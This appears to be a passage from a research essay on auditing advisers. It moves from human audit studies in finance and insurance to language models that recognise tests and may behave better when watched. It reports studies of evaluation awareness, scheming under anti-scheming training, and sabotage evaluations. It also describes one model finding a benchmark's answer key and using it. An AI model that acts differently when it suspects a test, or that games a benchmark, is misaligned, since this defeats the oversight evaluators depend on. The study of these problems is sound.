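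The advisers recommended actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge higher fees, in 142 visits. They recommended index funds, which cheaply track the market, in 21. In 84 visits they refused to give specific advice until the client moved her money to their firm. After 200 of the 284 visits, the actors still said they would go back to the same adviser with their own money, so a customer satisfaction survey would have missed the problem.

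Those totals don't depend on the random assignment, but the comparison between portfolios does. Compared with how they treated clients who chased returns, the advisers were 28 percentage points less likely to encourage clients with index funds to continue as they were, and 40 points more likely to discourage them. The index-fund portfolio was the closest to what finance textbooks recommend. The advisers often reacted to it favourably at first, then argued for changing it.

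An adviser who wanted fees would behave this way, but one who sincerely believed in active management would also talk clients out of index funds. The Canadian advisers in the previous section held expensive funds themselves. The random assignment shows that the portfolio caused the difference in advice, but not why the advisers responded to it as they did.

One result is harder to explain by sincere belief. Among clients with about $100,000, the advisers were 66 percentage points more likely to recommend active funds to those who held index funds than to those who chased returns. Among clients with about $50,000, there was no significant difference. Having more money to invest doesn't make active funds a better investment, but it does increase the fees they bring in. This evidence is weak, though, because the comparison divides only 49 index-fund visits between two groups.

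The advice on the employer's stock is hard to explain if the advisers cared only about fees. Selling the stock would have made the client safer and earned the adviser a fee, so an adviser had both honest and selfish reasons to recommend it. Yet the advisers didn't discourage this portfolio significantly more than they discouraged return-chasing, and they were 20 percentage points less likely to recommend active funds to these clients. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that the advisers didn't want to lose a client by criticising a company she liked. That motive is still commercial, but it leads to different advice from maximising the fee on each visit.

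Some financial planners objected that most of the people in the study were salespeople at banks and brokerages, not advisers. The planners said these people may have had no training in financial planning and no legal duty to put clients first, and that the study didn't check. The complaint is fair as a limit on who the results apply to. Mullainathan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the advisers earned commissions and that they visited very few who charged clients directly, because such advisers are expensive and usually serve wealthier people.

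But the objection doesn't affect the comparison between portfolios, because the researchers chose at random which portfolio each adviser saw. It also matters little to an ordinary saver with $50,000, since these are the advisers she is likely to consult.

In remarks to the *Middle Class Economics Forum*, Schoar (2015) reported that the advisers in the study who had a legal duty to their clients gave better and less biased advice than the brokers, and were less likely to move people out of index funds. This supports the planners' claim that the two groups differ, and it fits the idea that incentives shape advice. But nobody assigned the legal duty at random. People who take it on may already be better trained or more honest, so this comparison has the same weakness as ordinary records. The 2010 paper lists the effect of advisers' incentives as one question it could not answer without a larger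 sample of advisers who earn only client fees.

### Life insurance in India

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) studies life insurance in India, a market in which the right advice is easier to establish. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance and the similar endowment policy also serve as savings plans and cost far more. In the paper's example, a 35-year-old man wants 500,000 rupees of cover. An endowment policy from India's largest insurer would cost him 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, while a term policy with the same cover would cost 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. If he bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates, he would end up with 50% more money. But agents earn many times more commission on whole life insurance.

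In the first two dozen trial visits, every agent proposed a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had their actors say they wanted insurance only against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Even so, only 9% of the agents in the next set of trials gave the right advice. IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation, counts 229 meetings in Ahmedabad and 594 in Chennai for the full project.

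The main experiment varied customers' needs and beliefs independently. Some actors said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, which calls for term insurance. Others said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone, which might justify a whole life policy. Each actor also said he had heard that one of the two products might suit him. An agent who served his customers would respond to the need and correct the belief if it was wrong.

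The agents responded about equally to what the customer needed and what he had heard. They were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their advice if the customer needed it, and 10 points more likely if he had merely heard that it was good. They usually added it to a whole life policy. Of the customers who needed term insurance, only 5% were advised to buy term alone, while 74% were advised to buy whole life alone.

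The agents went along with a customer's belief in term insurance even when whole life suited him better and would have paid them more. A commission motive can still explain this, because an agent who argues with a customer and loses the sale earns nothing. Like the advisor in the running example, the agent has to consider what the receiver will accept.

When customers needed term insurance and had heard that it was good, agents who recommended it proposed about 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000 rupees a year. Agents who recommended whole life proposed less than a quarter of that cover, 522,000 rupees, for a similar premium of about 28,000. According to the actors, agents typically began by estimating how much the customer could pay each month. The customer's need for cover doesn't explain starting there, but an agent whose commission is a share of the premium has good reason to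 do so.

The researchers also varied where the customer had heard about the product. When he needed term insurance but believed in whole life, agents were about 10 points more likely to offer term if he said his information came from a rival agent instead of a friend. In a separate experiment, customers who claimed some knowledge of insurance were also about 10 points more likely to get a recommendation that included term, though this result is only marginally significant. An agent with a fixed habit would not have varied the advice in these ways.

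But Anagol and colleagues concede that they couldn't observe what agents inferred from the script. A customer who says he has heard good things about whole life may sound like he needs help with saving, which would make it reasonable to offer him whole life. They reply that if agents had inferred this, they would have paid less attention to a belief that contradicted the customer's stated need, and the study found no significant sign of that. The argument is sensible, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

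The agents' ignorance is the more serious problem. The official study guide for Indian agents taught that nothing else can replicate whole life insurance, and one agent in the experiment described a whole life policy as term insurance. The actors could invent a customer, but they didn't change what the agents knew about the products. In the published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) add a survey of agents and attribute the poor advice to both limited product knowledge and commissions. To separate these two causes, an actor could have shown each agent the calculation for term insurance plus savings and asked again.

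Laboratory experiments can be designed to rule out ignorance as a cause of bad advice. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which advisors always knew what was best for the client. About a third of them consistently chose the option that paid them most, and roughly another third tried to do what was best for the client. The rest were inconsistent or had mixed motives. Because the selfish third knew the right answer, they can't have been making honest mistakes.

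### What experiments cost

Auditing people in this way means deceiving them and taking up their time. The Indian meetings averaged about 35 minutes and the Boston ones about an hour, all spent on customers who were never going to buy. Anagol and colleagues waited at least four weeks before sending anyone back to the same agent, partly to limit the burden. They also told their actors not to lie, and fitted the scripts to the actors' real families. But an actor who says one day that he can't save without help, and another day that he only wants cheap cover, can hardly mean both. Such deception may be justified when the advice costs people their savings, as it did here. Auditing a language model doesn't take up an adviser's time.

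Live actors can also differ in ways that the experimenter doesn't intend. Researchers have long debated this problem in studies of discrimination where a black and a white tester apply for the same job with matching qualifications. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, argues that such comparisons assume unobserved qualities have the same distribution in both groups. If one tester is more charming, the employer may be responding to charm rather than to race.

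Written applications solve part of this, since their contents can be identical. But Neumark (2012) explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that the results can still mislead if the hidden qualities vary more in one group than in the other. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who have a fair chance of being outstanding. If the applications are mediocre, he will favour the more variable group, even if he thinks both groups are equally good on average. Neumark proposes a statistical correction, which requires the researcher to vary the qualifications as well.

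An auditor of advisors can avoid some of this because the same actor can play several profiles. A job applicant can't change his race from one application to the next, but an actor in India could express different beliefs on different days. Anagol and colleagues could therefore compare results for the same actor across profiles. In Boston, each actor kept the same portfolio throughout to avoid confusion, so an actor's persuasiveness or awkwardness affected the results for that portfolio alone. Random assignment evens out such differences only if there are many actors.

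Finally, the auditor may invent profiles that no real receiver has. If she draws age, income, job and beliefs independently, she will eventually produce a penniless young retired surgeon. The advisor's treatment of him is weak evidence of how it treats anyone else. Even plausible profiles can give a misleading average. In the running example, suppose half of the auditor's invented receivers buy at 50% and half at 75%. The paid advisor recommends 2/7 of the bad products overall, or 29%. If nine in ten of its real customers buy at 50%, it actually recommends 40%. The auditor can correct this by weighting her results to match the real customers, or by starting from real profiles and changing one feature at a time, but both methods require the ordinary records that observers rely on.

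An odd profile may also reveal the test. To prevent this, the Boston researchers varied the funds and amounts in the portfolios and how the actors took notes. Only one adviser remarked on the clients' unusual preference for exchange-traded funds.

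## The case that a recognised test shows little

Experimenters assume that an advisor treats invented customers like real ones. If it instead changes its advice whenever it suspects a test, the auditor can't infer from the results what it recommends when it suspects nothing.

Suppose the paid advisor in the running example recognises 90% of tests, never mistakes a real customer for a test, and recommends only good products when it suspects a test. It still recommends 3/7 of the bad products, or about 43%, to real customers. In the audit, it recommends bad products only in the 10% of tests it fails to recognise, so the auditor records a rate of 0.1 × 3/7, or about 4%.

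An auditor can't tell from the data how the advisor treats real customers. If she knew that it recognised 90% of tests, she could divide the observed rate by 0.1 and recover the 43%. But she doesn't know this, and a rate of 4% also fits an advisor that recognises no tests and occasionally makes an honest mistake.

The experiments in the previous section also become much weaker. If the paid advisor recognises 90% of tests, its chance of getting through six unmistakably bad products without recommending one rises from 3.5% to 77%. Without recognition, it recommends 3/7 of bad products to receivers who buy at 50% and 1/7 to those who buy at 75%. With recognition, the auditor sees rates of only 4.3% and 1.4%, so she needs about 530 queries per version to detect the difference, instead of about 36.

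Uneven recognition can even create a false difference between customers. Suppose an advisor habitually recommends 3/7 of the bad products to everyone, but recommends none when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of the tests with ordinary customers and 90% of those with unusually demanding ones, the auditor will see it recommend about 21% of the bad products to ordinary customers and 4% to demanding ones. Even with random assignment, she would wrongly conclude that it tailors its advice to demanding customers, when it only finds them less believable.

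In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's measurements were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same figures. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, which supports the argument that auditors should watch ordinary use.

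Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software for this purpose, but a language model could develop a similar pattern without anyone intending it, because it learns from large amounts of text and from training exercises that may resemble tests.

### What a test result still supports

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) formalise the argument in *The Evaluation Differential*. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that continue ordinary use, and prove that a score averaged over both conditions can't reveal this difference.

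The proof needs only two models. One always shows the behaviour in tests and never in ordinary use, so its differential is 1. The other shows it half the time in both conditions, so its differential is 0. If half of the data come from each condition, both models have an overall rate of one half. An auditor who has only test data is even worse off, because she has no rate from ordinary use to compare with the test rate.

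A reassuring result can also mislead. To take invented figures, suppose a model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues aims of its own, in 5% of tests, and a regulator will accept a rate of up to 10% in ordinary use. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, and the model fails the standard it seemed to meet. The auditor therefore has to know how much testing suppresses scheming before she can compare a test result with a limit.

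An auditor can still learn something from a test the advisor recognises. If the advisor recommends an unmistakably bad product, it is capable of doing so, even if it suspected a test. If the auditor also knows that suspicion only makes the advisor more careful, the rate of bad recommendations she records is a minimum for ordinary use. A high rate is then strong evidence of a problem in ordinary use, but a low rate does little to rule one out. She needs evidence that suspicion has this effect, though, because some models become less careful when they suspect a test.

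A test can also mislead when the advisor doesn't suspect it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK government's AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores on the institute's scale differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their input as a question. An auditor who asks only neat questions could therefore get unrepresentative advice even from an advisor with no concept of a test.

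### How far the advice can differ

An auditor can limit the problem by making her tests resemble ordinary use, and a standard result in probability gives the limit. Let x stand for everything the advisor sees in one query about a bad product, including the product details, the customer profile and the wording. Let T(x) be the probability of that query in the audit, and D(x) its probability in ordinary use, or deployment. The *total variation distance* between the two is

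δ = ½ Σ |T(x) − D(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible queries. It is 0 if the audit and ordinary use produce every query equally often, and 1 if they have no queries in common. It also has a practical meaning. Someone who sees one query, equally likely to come from either source, and makes the best possible guess about which, is right with probability (1 + δ)/2. At δ = 0.05, that is 52.5% of the time.

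Now let f(x) be the probability that the advisor recommends the bad product when it sees x. Its average rate in the audit minus its average rate in ordinary use is

Σ f(x) [T(x) − D(x)].

A term in this sum is positive only if the query is more common in the audit. Since f(x) can't exceed 1, the sum is largest when the advisor always recommends the product on those queries and never on the others. It then equals the total amount by which T exceeds D on those queries. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so T falls short of D by the same total on the other queries. Each total is therefore δ, half of Σ |T(x) − D(x)|. The same argument works with T and D exchanged, so the two rates can differ by at most δ.

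Suppose the advisor recommends 4% of bad products in an audit for which δ is 0.05. Then it recommends at most 9% of them in ordinary use, whatever its objective and however hard it tries to recognise tests. An advisor that recognises 90% of tests without false alarms requires a δ of at least 0.9, so it is impossible here.

The bound assumes that the advisor's rule stays fixed, so it doesn't cover advice given after the company retrains the model or changes its instructions. It also requires x to include everything the advisor sees. If the auditor copies a customer's question exactly but leaves out the account history that normally comes with it, the advisor can use the omission to recognise the test.

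The limit is also weaker if the advisor remembers earlier queries, because it can combine small clues. If each test query is within δ of a real one, given what came before, then replacing a session's real queries with test queries one at a time adds at most δ per replacement to the session's distance from the original. After n replacements, the distance can be as large as nδ. At δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5 after ten queries and 1 after twenty, when it no longer rules anything out.

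The actual distance may be smaller than this. Suppose 5% of test queries contain a detail that no real customer would mention, and the rest are indistinguishable from real ones. The chance that at least one of ten independent queries contains such a detail is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and for twenty queries it is 64%. An auditor of a language model can often avoid this increase by starting a new conversation for each query.

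In practice, nobody can calculate δ for natural language, because there are far too many possible queries. A judge that can tell tests from ordinary use puts a lower bound on δ, but a judge's failure doesn't show that δ is small, because a better judge might succeed. Auditors have proposed ways to reduce δ, such as replaying real conversations or hiding test queries among real ones, but the bound guarantees little unless they have good reason to believe that δ is small.

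### Why revealing tests tend to stand out

The experiments that best separated the paid advisor from the honest one used a receiver who needs to be 75% sure before buying and an unmistakably bad product. Both may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose nine in ten real customers buy when they are 50% sure and the rest need to be 75% sure. An auditor who uses equal numbers of each creates a distance of 0.4 between her tests and ordinary use through the mix of customers alone, however natural her wording is.

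She could choose a smaller contrast, such as 50% against 60%, if customers who buy at 60% are more common. But she would then need about 170 queries per version instead of 36. If the advisor remembers earlier queries, the longer session could make the test easier to recognise overall, despite the milder profiles.

A rare type of customer doesn't have to make the advisor suspect a test, though. If some real customers do need to be 75% sure, an advisor that is honest to everyone of that type is honest to the real ones too. The unrealistic mix of customers then doesn't matter, as long as the auditor reports the results for each type separately. States that hardly ever occur are a harder problem. A real seller has little reason to give its advisor a technical file stating that a kitchen scale can't weigh anything, so such a file would give the advisor a good reason to suspect a test.

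Souly, Kirk and colleagues met this difficulty in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), when they tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company. They distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible user or a fake-looking file, from suspicion caused by the task itself. To reduce the environmental kind, they built a simulation closely modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and compared its transcripts with records of AISI staff using the real tool.

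When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary programming tasks through their simulation, the models could hardly tell that it was an evaluation. The researchers showed three of the models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from an evaluation. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the simulation contained opportunities for sabotage, the models recognised it with high accuracy, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes were high.

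Souly and colleagues suggest this may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise in situations where companies probably don't yet use these models. A realistic environment didn't solve the problem for the tasks that mattered most. They add that if the same tasks were equally common in ordinary use, models would be suspicious there too, and the results would still be reasonably representative. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of not being caught.

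Tests of deception, which are closer to an audit of an advisor, seem to have the same weakness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* uses *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate testing from deployment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The trained probes classified current deception evaluations as test-like. This suggests that models may already represent such evaluations as artificial, though it doesn't show that the models behave differently as a result.

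### How well language models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each was an evaluation. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task.

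AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". "Receiver" here is a term from radar and doesn't refer to a receiver of advice. Researchers have the model score each transcript on how much it looks like a test. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

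These figures come from *EvalDetectBench* (2026), in which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues built on the earlier work with newer models and transcripts. They tested 12 models on 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts. For each model, they chose up to five questions from a list of 20, such as whether the interaction seemed to come from a real need or from an attempt to probe the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation.

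The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. All 12 are now older models, so current systems would probably score higher.

AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, so a model could score 0.89 while calling all of them tests, or none of them. It also doesn't show an auditor at what level of suspicion the model would change its behaviour.

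A model with a score of 0.89 might, for example, recognise about 80% of tests and wrongly suspect about 20% of real conversations. If the paid advisor had this ability and became honest whenever it suspected a test, it would recommend about 9% of bad products in the audit and 34% in ordinary use. The gap is still large, but the advisor would be honest with one real customer in five. If only one conversation in a thousand were a test, almost all the conversations it suspected would be with real customers.

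We can also convert these scores into a minimum for δ. At any threshold of suspicion, the share of tests a model recognises can exceed the share of deployment transcripts it mistakes for tests by at most δ. An AUROC of A therefore requires δ to be at least 1 − √(2(1−A)), which is 0.31 for a score of 0.76 and 0.53 for a score of 0.89. For transcripts like these, the bound allows behaviour in tests and in deployment to differ by more than 50 percentage points, but it doesn't show that the behaviour does differ.

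A model judging whether a transcript is a test may be responding partly to which model wrote it. Li and colleagues had six models judge deployment transcripts from all six, to separate the judge's effect from the writer's. The writer accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. Every judge rated the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. If most of a study's deployment transcripts come from one model and most of its tests from another, a judge can seem to recognise tests when it is partly recognising a model's style.

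Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the last few replies, but the bias remained. They recommend taking the deployment transcripts from the judge's own family of models, and offer a statistical correction for when that isn't possible. Using a fixed set of questions could also lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model. Differences of a few hundredths between models are therefore weak evidence about which recognises tests best.

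They treat their results as an upper limit on what models recognise without prompting, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The deployment transcripts came from public collections of chats and programming sessions, so the scores may not apply to conversations about which product to buy.

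### Suspicion that goes unmentioned

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes remark that they may be taking a test. Developers often report the rate of these remarks because they are easy to count. Li and colleagues note that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model for misalignment because the model remarked so often on being evaluated that the results would have been unreliable.

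A model's failure to mention a test is harder to interpret. In the AISI case study, the preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when Souly and colleagues asked, the preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the sabotage scenarios. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. They also counted passing remarks, after which models often treated the situation as real.

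*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI figures published by Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. From the first model to the second, the share of evaluations the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it spontaneously mentioned an evaluation fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less likely to suspect it was being evaluated.

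Asking afterwards may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working, so researchers also look at internal activity. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and separated evaluation prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. But a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The prompts whose internal activity looked most test-like were barely more likely to produce a remark about being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a randomly chosen internal signal.

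This shows that a model can carry information about a test without mentioning it, but not necessarily that it uses the information. Heidari and colleagues compared benchmark questions with real chats, which also differ in topic, style and length. They built the probe from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the setting as an evaluation. This makes it less likely that style alone explains the result, but doesn't exclude it.

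Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Anthropic's research on its own models. Using an interpretability method that translates internal activity into text, Anthropic's researchers found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Both test rates are much higher than the rate of spoken suspicion, which was about 9% in one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

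To check whether such methods work, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a particular symbol in its answer when it took a prompt for an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol mostly worked as intended. It almost disappeared when they told the model that it wasn't being evaluated, and on most datasets it became much more common when they told the model that it was.

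They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using three families of methods built without knowledge of what the symbol meant. At the best point for reading the activity, the best methods from the three families had median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four datasets. On some datasets, these methods did no better than chance. The symbol also appeared far more often on exam-style questions than on harmful requests, so this model recognised only some kinds of test. An auditor can't yet rely on these methods to show that an advisor didn't suspect it was being tested.

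### Whether recognition changes the advice

A model may recognise a test and still give the advice it would have given otherwise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it. Only the last makes a test result misleading. A high AUROC shows only that an advisor has the means to behave differently in a test. A steering sensor likewise gives a car the means to detect a laboratory, but most cars with one don't behave differently there.

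Models do sometimes act on their recognition of a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, while answering questions from the web research benchmark BrowseComp, guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its score therefore reflected more than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, so researchers have tried changing how strongly a model suspects a test and recording the effect. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about evaluation and decreased when they added them. Training against scheming also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests. This evidence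 is the closest to the running example because the models behaved better when they suspected that someone was watching.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, instead changed the internals of three open models to raise or suppress reasoning about tests. They gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had one version that named a real institution and another that named an obviously fictional one. The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks that named real institutions.

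| Model | Unmodified | Suspicion suppressed | Suspicion raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 fits the argument about recognised tests because it carried out twice as many harmful tasks when it was less suspicious of being tested, so an ordinary test would have made it look safer than it was. QwQ and Distill-Qwen, however, did more harm when they were more suspicious. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model that thinks a situation is an exercise may try to please the examiner or ignore the consequences. Even without any adjustment, all three models carried out more tasks when the institution was fictional. QwQ carried them out 69.7% of the time for fictional institutions and 36.2% of the time for real ones.

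The study used only 150 tasks, so changes of two or three percentage points mean little. The adjustments may also have altered more than suspicion, since both raised Qwen3's rate at least slightly. The large effects appeared only in the tasks that required the model to use a tool. On two other sets of harmful requests, a judging model found no significant change in how often the models complied. Still, the large effects show that an auditor can't assume suspicion always improves behaviour.

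Other researchers have found much smaller effects. According to Donnelly and colleagues, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht and colleagues, 2026) found that inserting or removing remarks about evaluation in the reasoning of open-weight models changed their answers slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who looked for a "compliance gap", a difference in how readily models comply depending on whether they think they are being observed. Only five of 25 models had a gap above 1%.

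The disagreement may arise partly because removing a model's remark about being tested doesn't remove its recognition of the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* explicitly avoids assuming that it does. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models that had learned how evaluations work could behave more safely without ever mentioning one. If recognition remains after the remark is removed, the small effects Knecht and colleagues found concern what models say about tests, and silent recognition could have a larger effect.

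But this can't be the whole explanation, because Schoen and colleagues also edited written reasoning and did find an effect. They studied covert actions in different models, whereas Knecht and colleagues studied a range of answers from open-weight models. Suspicion may matter most when a model has something to hide, which is also when an auditor most needs to trust the result. The existing experiments differ too much to establish this.

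Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test. Suspicion could cause the safer behaviour, but a blatantly harmful request could also cause both the suspicion and the refusal, so the correlation doesn't settle whether suspicion changes behaviour. Similarly, the unmodified models in Abdelnabi and Salem's data carried out fewer of the tasks that made them suspicious. Abdelnabi and Salem think those tasks were probably more harmful to begin with.

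There is therefore much stronger evidence that models can recognise tests than that they change their behaviour as a result, and the size and direction of the change vary between models. None of these experiments measured whether a model recommends worse products to customers it believes are real. If an advisor can recognise tests, a clean audit is compatible with both honest advice and the paid advisor's 43%, and a bad result may come from an advisor that thought nobody would buy anything.

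## How far experimental variation narrows the objective

If the advisor treats every test as real, the conditions the auditor can change determine how much more she can learn by experimenting than by watching.

Changing the receiver's threshold is enough to expose the harmful advisor described earlier, which loses 1 when it sells a good product and gains 2 when it sells a bad one. Its records match the commission-seller's when receivers buy at 50%. With receivers who buy at 75%, it would have to sell three good products for each bad one, losing 3 to gain 2, so it stops selling, while the commission-seller still sells 40 products out of 100. If G is the payoff from a good sale and B the payoff from a bad one, an advisor with negative G and positive B stops selling once the threshold passes B / (B − G), which is 2/3 here. The auditor can find this point by trying several thresholds and use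 it to work out the ratio of G to B.

The method fails for an advisor that wants both kinds of sale but values them differently. Suppose a good sale is worth 1 to the advisor and a bad sale is worth 1 − c, where 0 ≤ c < 1. The pure commission-seller has c = 0. For the advisor that gives half weight to the buyer's interests, a bad sale is worth a third of a good one, so c = 2/3.

Whenever c is below 1, the advisor gains from selling both good and bad products, so it recommends all the good ones and as many bad ones as receivers will accept. The share of bad products it recommends depends only on the prior and the threshold. Even with unlimited queries at every prior and threshold, the auditor would therefore learn only that c is below 1.

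To measure c, she has to make the advisor choose between a bad sale and something else it values. Computer scientists have worked out which changes in conditions are enough to reveal an agent's objective, although their agents act for themselves rather than advise others.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In each situation, the agent chooses an action, which sets the probabilities of which situation comes next. It tries to maximise the total reward it collects, usually counting later rewards for less. The papers call these situations "states", but they are different from the state that an advisor knows about. An *environment* is everything except the reward, including the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, and the discount on later rewards.

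Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If an agent gets the same reward everywhere, its reward can't be identified from its behaviour either, because any behaviour suits it equally well, as with Mensch's indifferent advisor. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability* and argue that it is superficial.

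They call the rest *experimental unidentifiability*. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y, which lies on the way. The experimenter can't tell which from one maze, but she can move the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, she learns that it values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

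Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose environments freely needs very few of them. Let d be the number of situations and ε the precision she wants, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Her search has two stages.

1. She finds the best and worst situations. She puts the situations in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other member of the pair. Since she can test all the pairs in one environment, each environment halves the number of candidates.
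2. She measures every other situation against those two. The agent can stay where it is for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst situation with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it takes the gamble, its present situation is worth at most 1 − α. She then changes α to halve the remaining range, and can do this for every situation at the same time.

The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε). With d = 100 situations and a precision of ε = 0.001, it takes about seven environments to find the best situation, seven to find the worst, and ten for the measurements.

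Few experimenters have this much freedom. When they must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh suggest picking at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. If the best possible plan uses n environments, this rule comes within ε of that plan's result using at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is a bound on the volume of the initial set of possible rewards.

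They also simulated an agent in a maze of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With behaviour from only one maze, the best of the many methods they tried was still off by more than 5 on the value of at least one square.

The proof for the two-stage search assumes that the agent never makes a mistake and that its reward depends only on its situation. It also assumes that the experimenter knows exactly where each action leads and can see what the agent would do in every situation.

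### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need far fewer environments because their agent is less consistent. It maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes every action sometimes and better ones more often. Let λ be the size of the bonus. The probability that the agent takes action a in situation s is

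π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ),

where V(s) is the value to the agent of being in s, and Q(s,a) is the reward for taking a there plus the discounted value of what follows. An agent that never errs shows only which of two actions it prefers. The frequencies of this agent's choices also show how strongly it prefers one to the other.

Yet even perfect knowledge of these frequencies in one environment doesn't reveal the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that we can choose any values v(s) we like and find exactly one reward that fits:

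f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Here γ is the discount factor, T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over s′. With n situations and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The action frequencies in each situation add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) of them are independent, which leaves n of the reward numbers undetermined. This ambiguity arises because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for what it leads to later.

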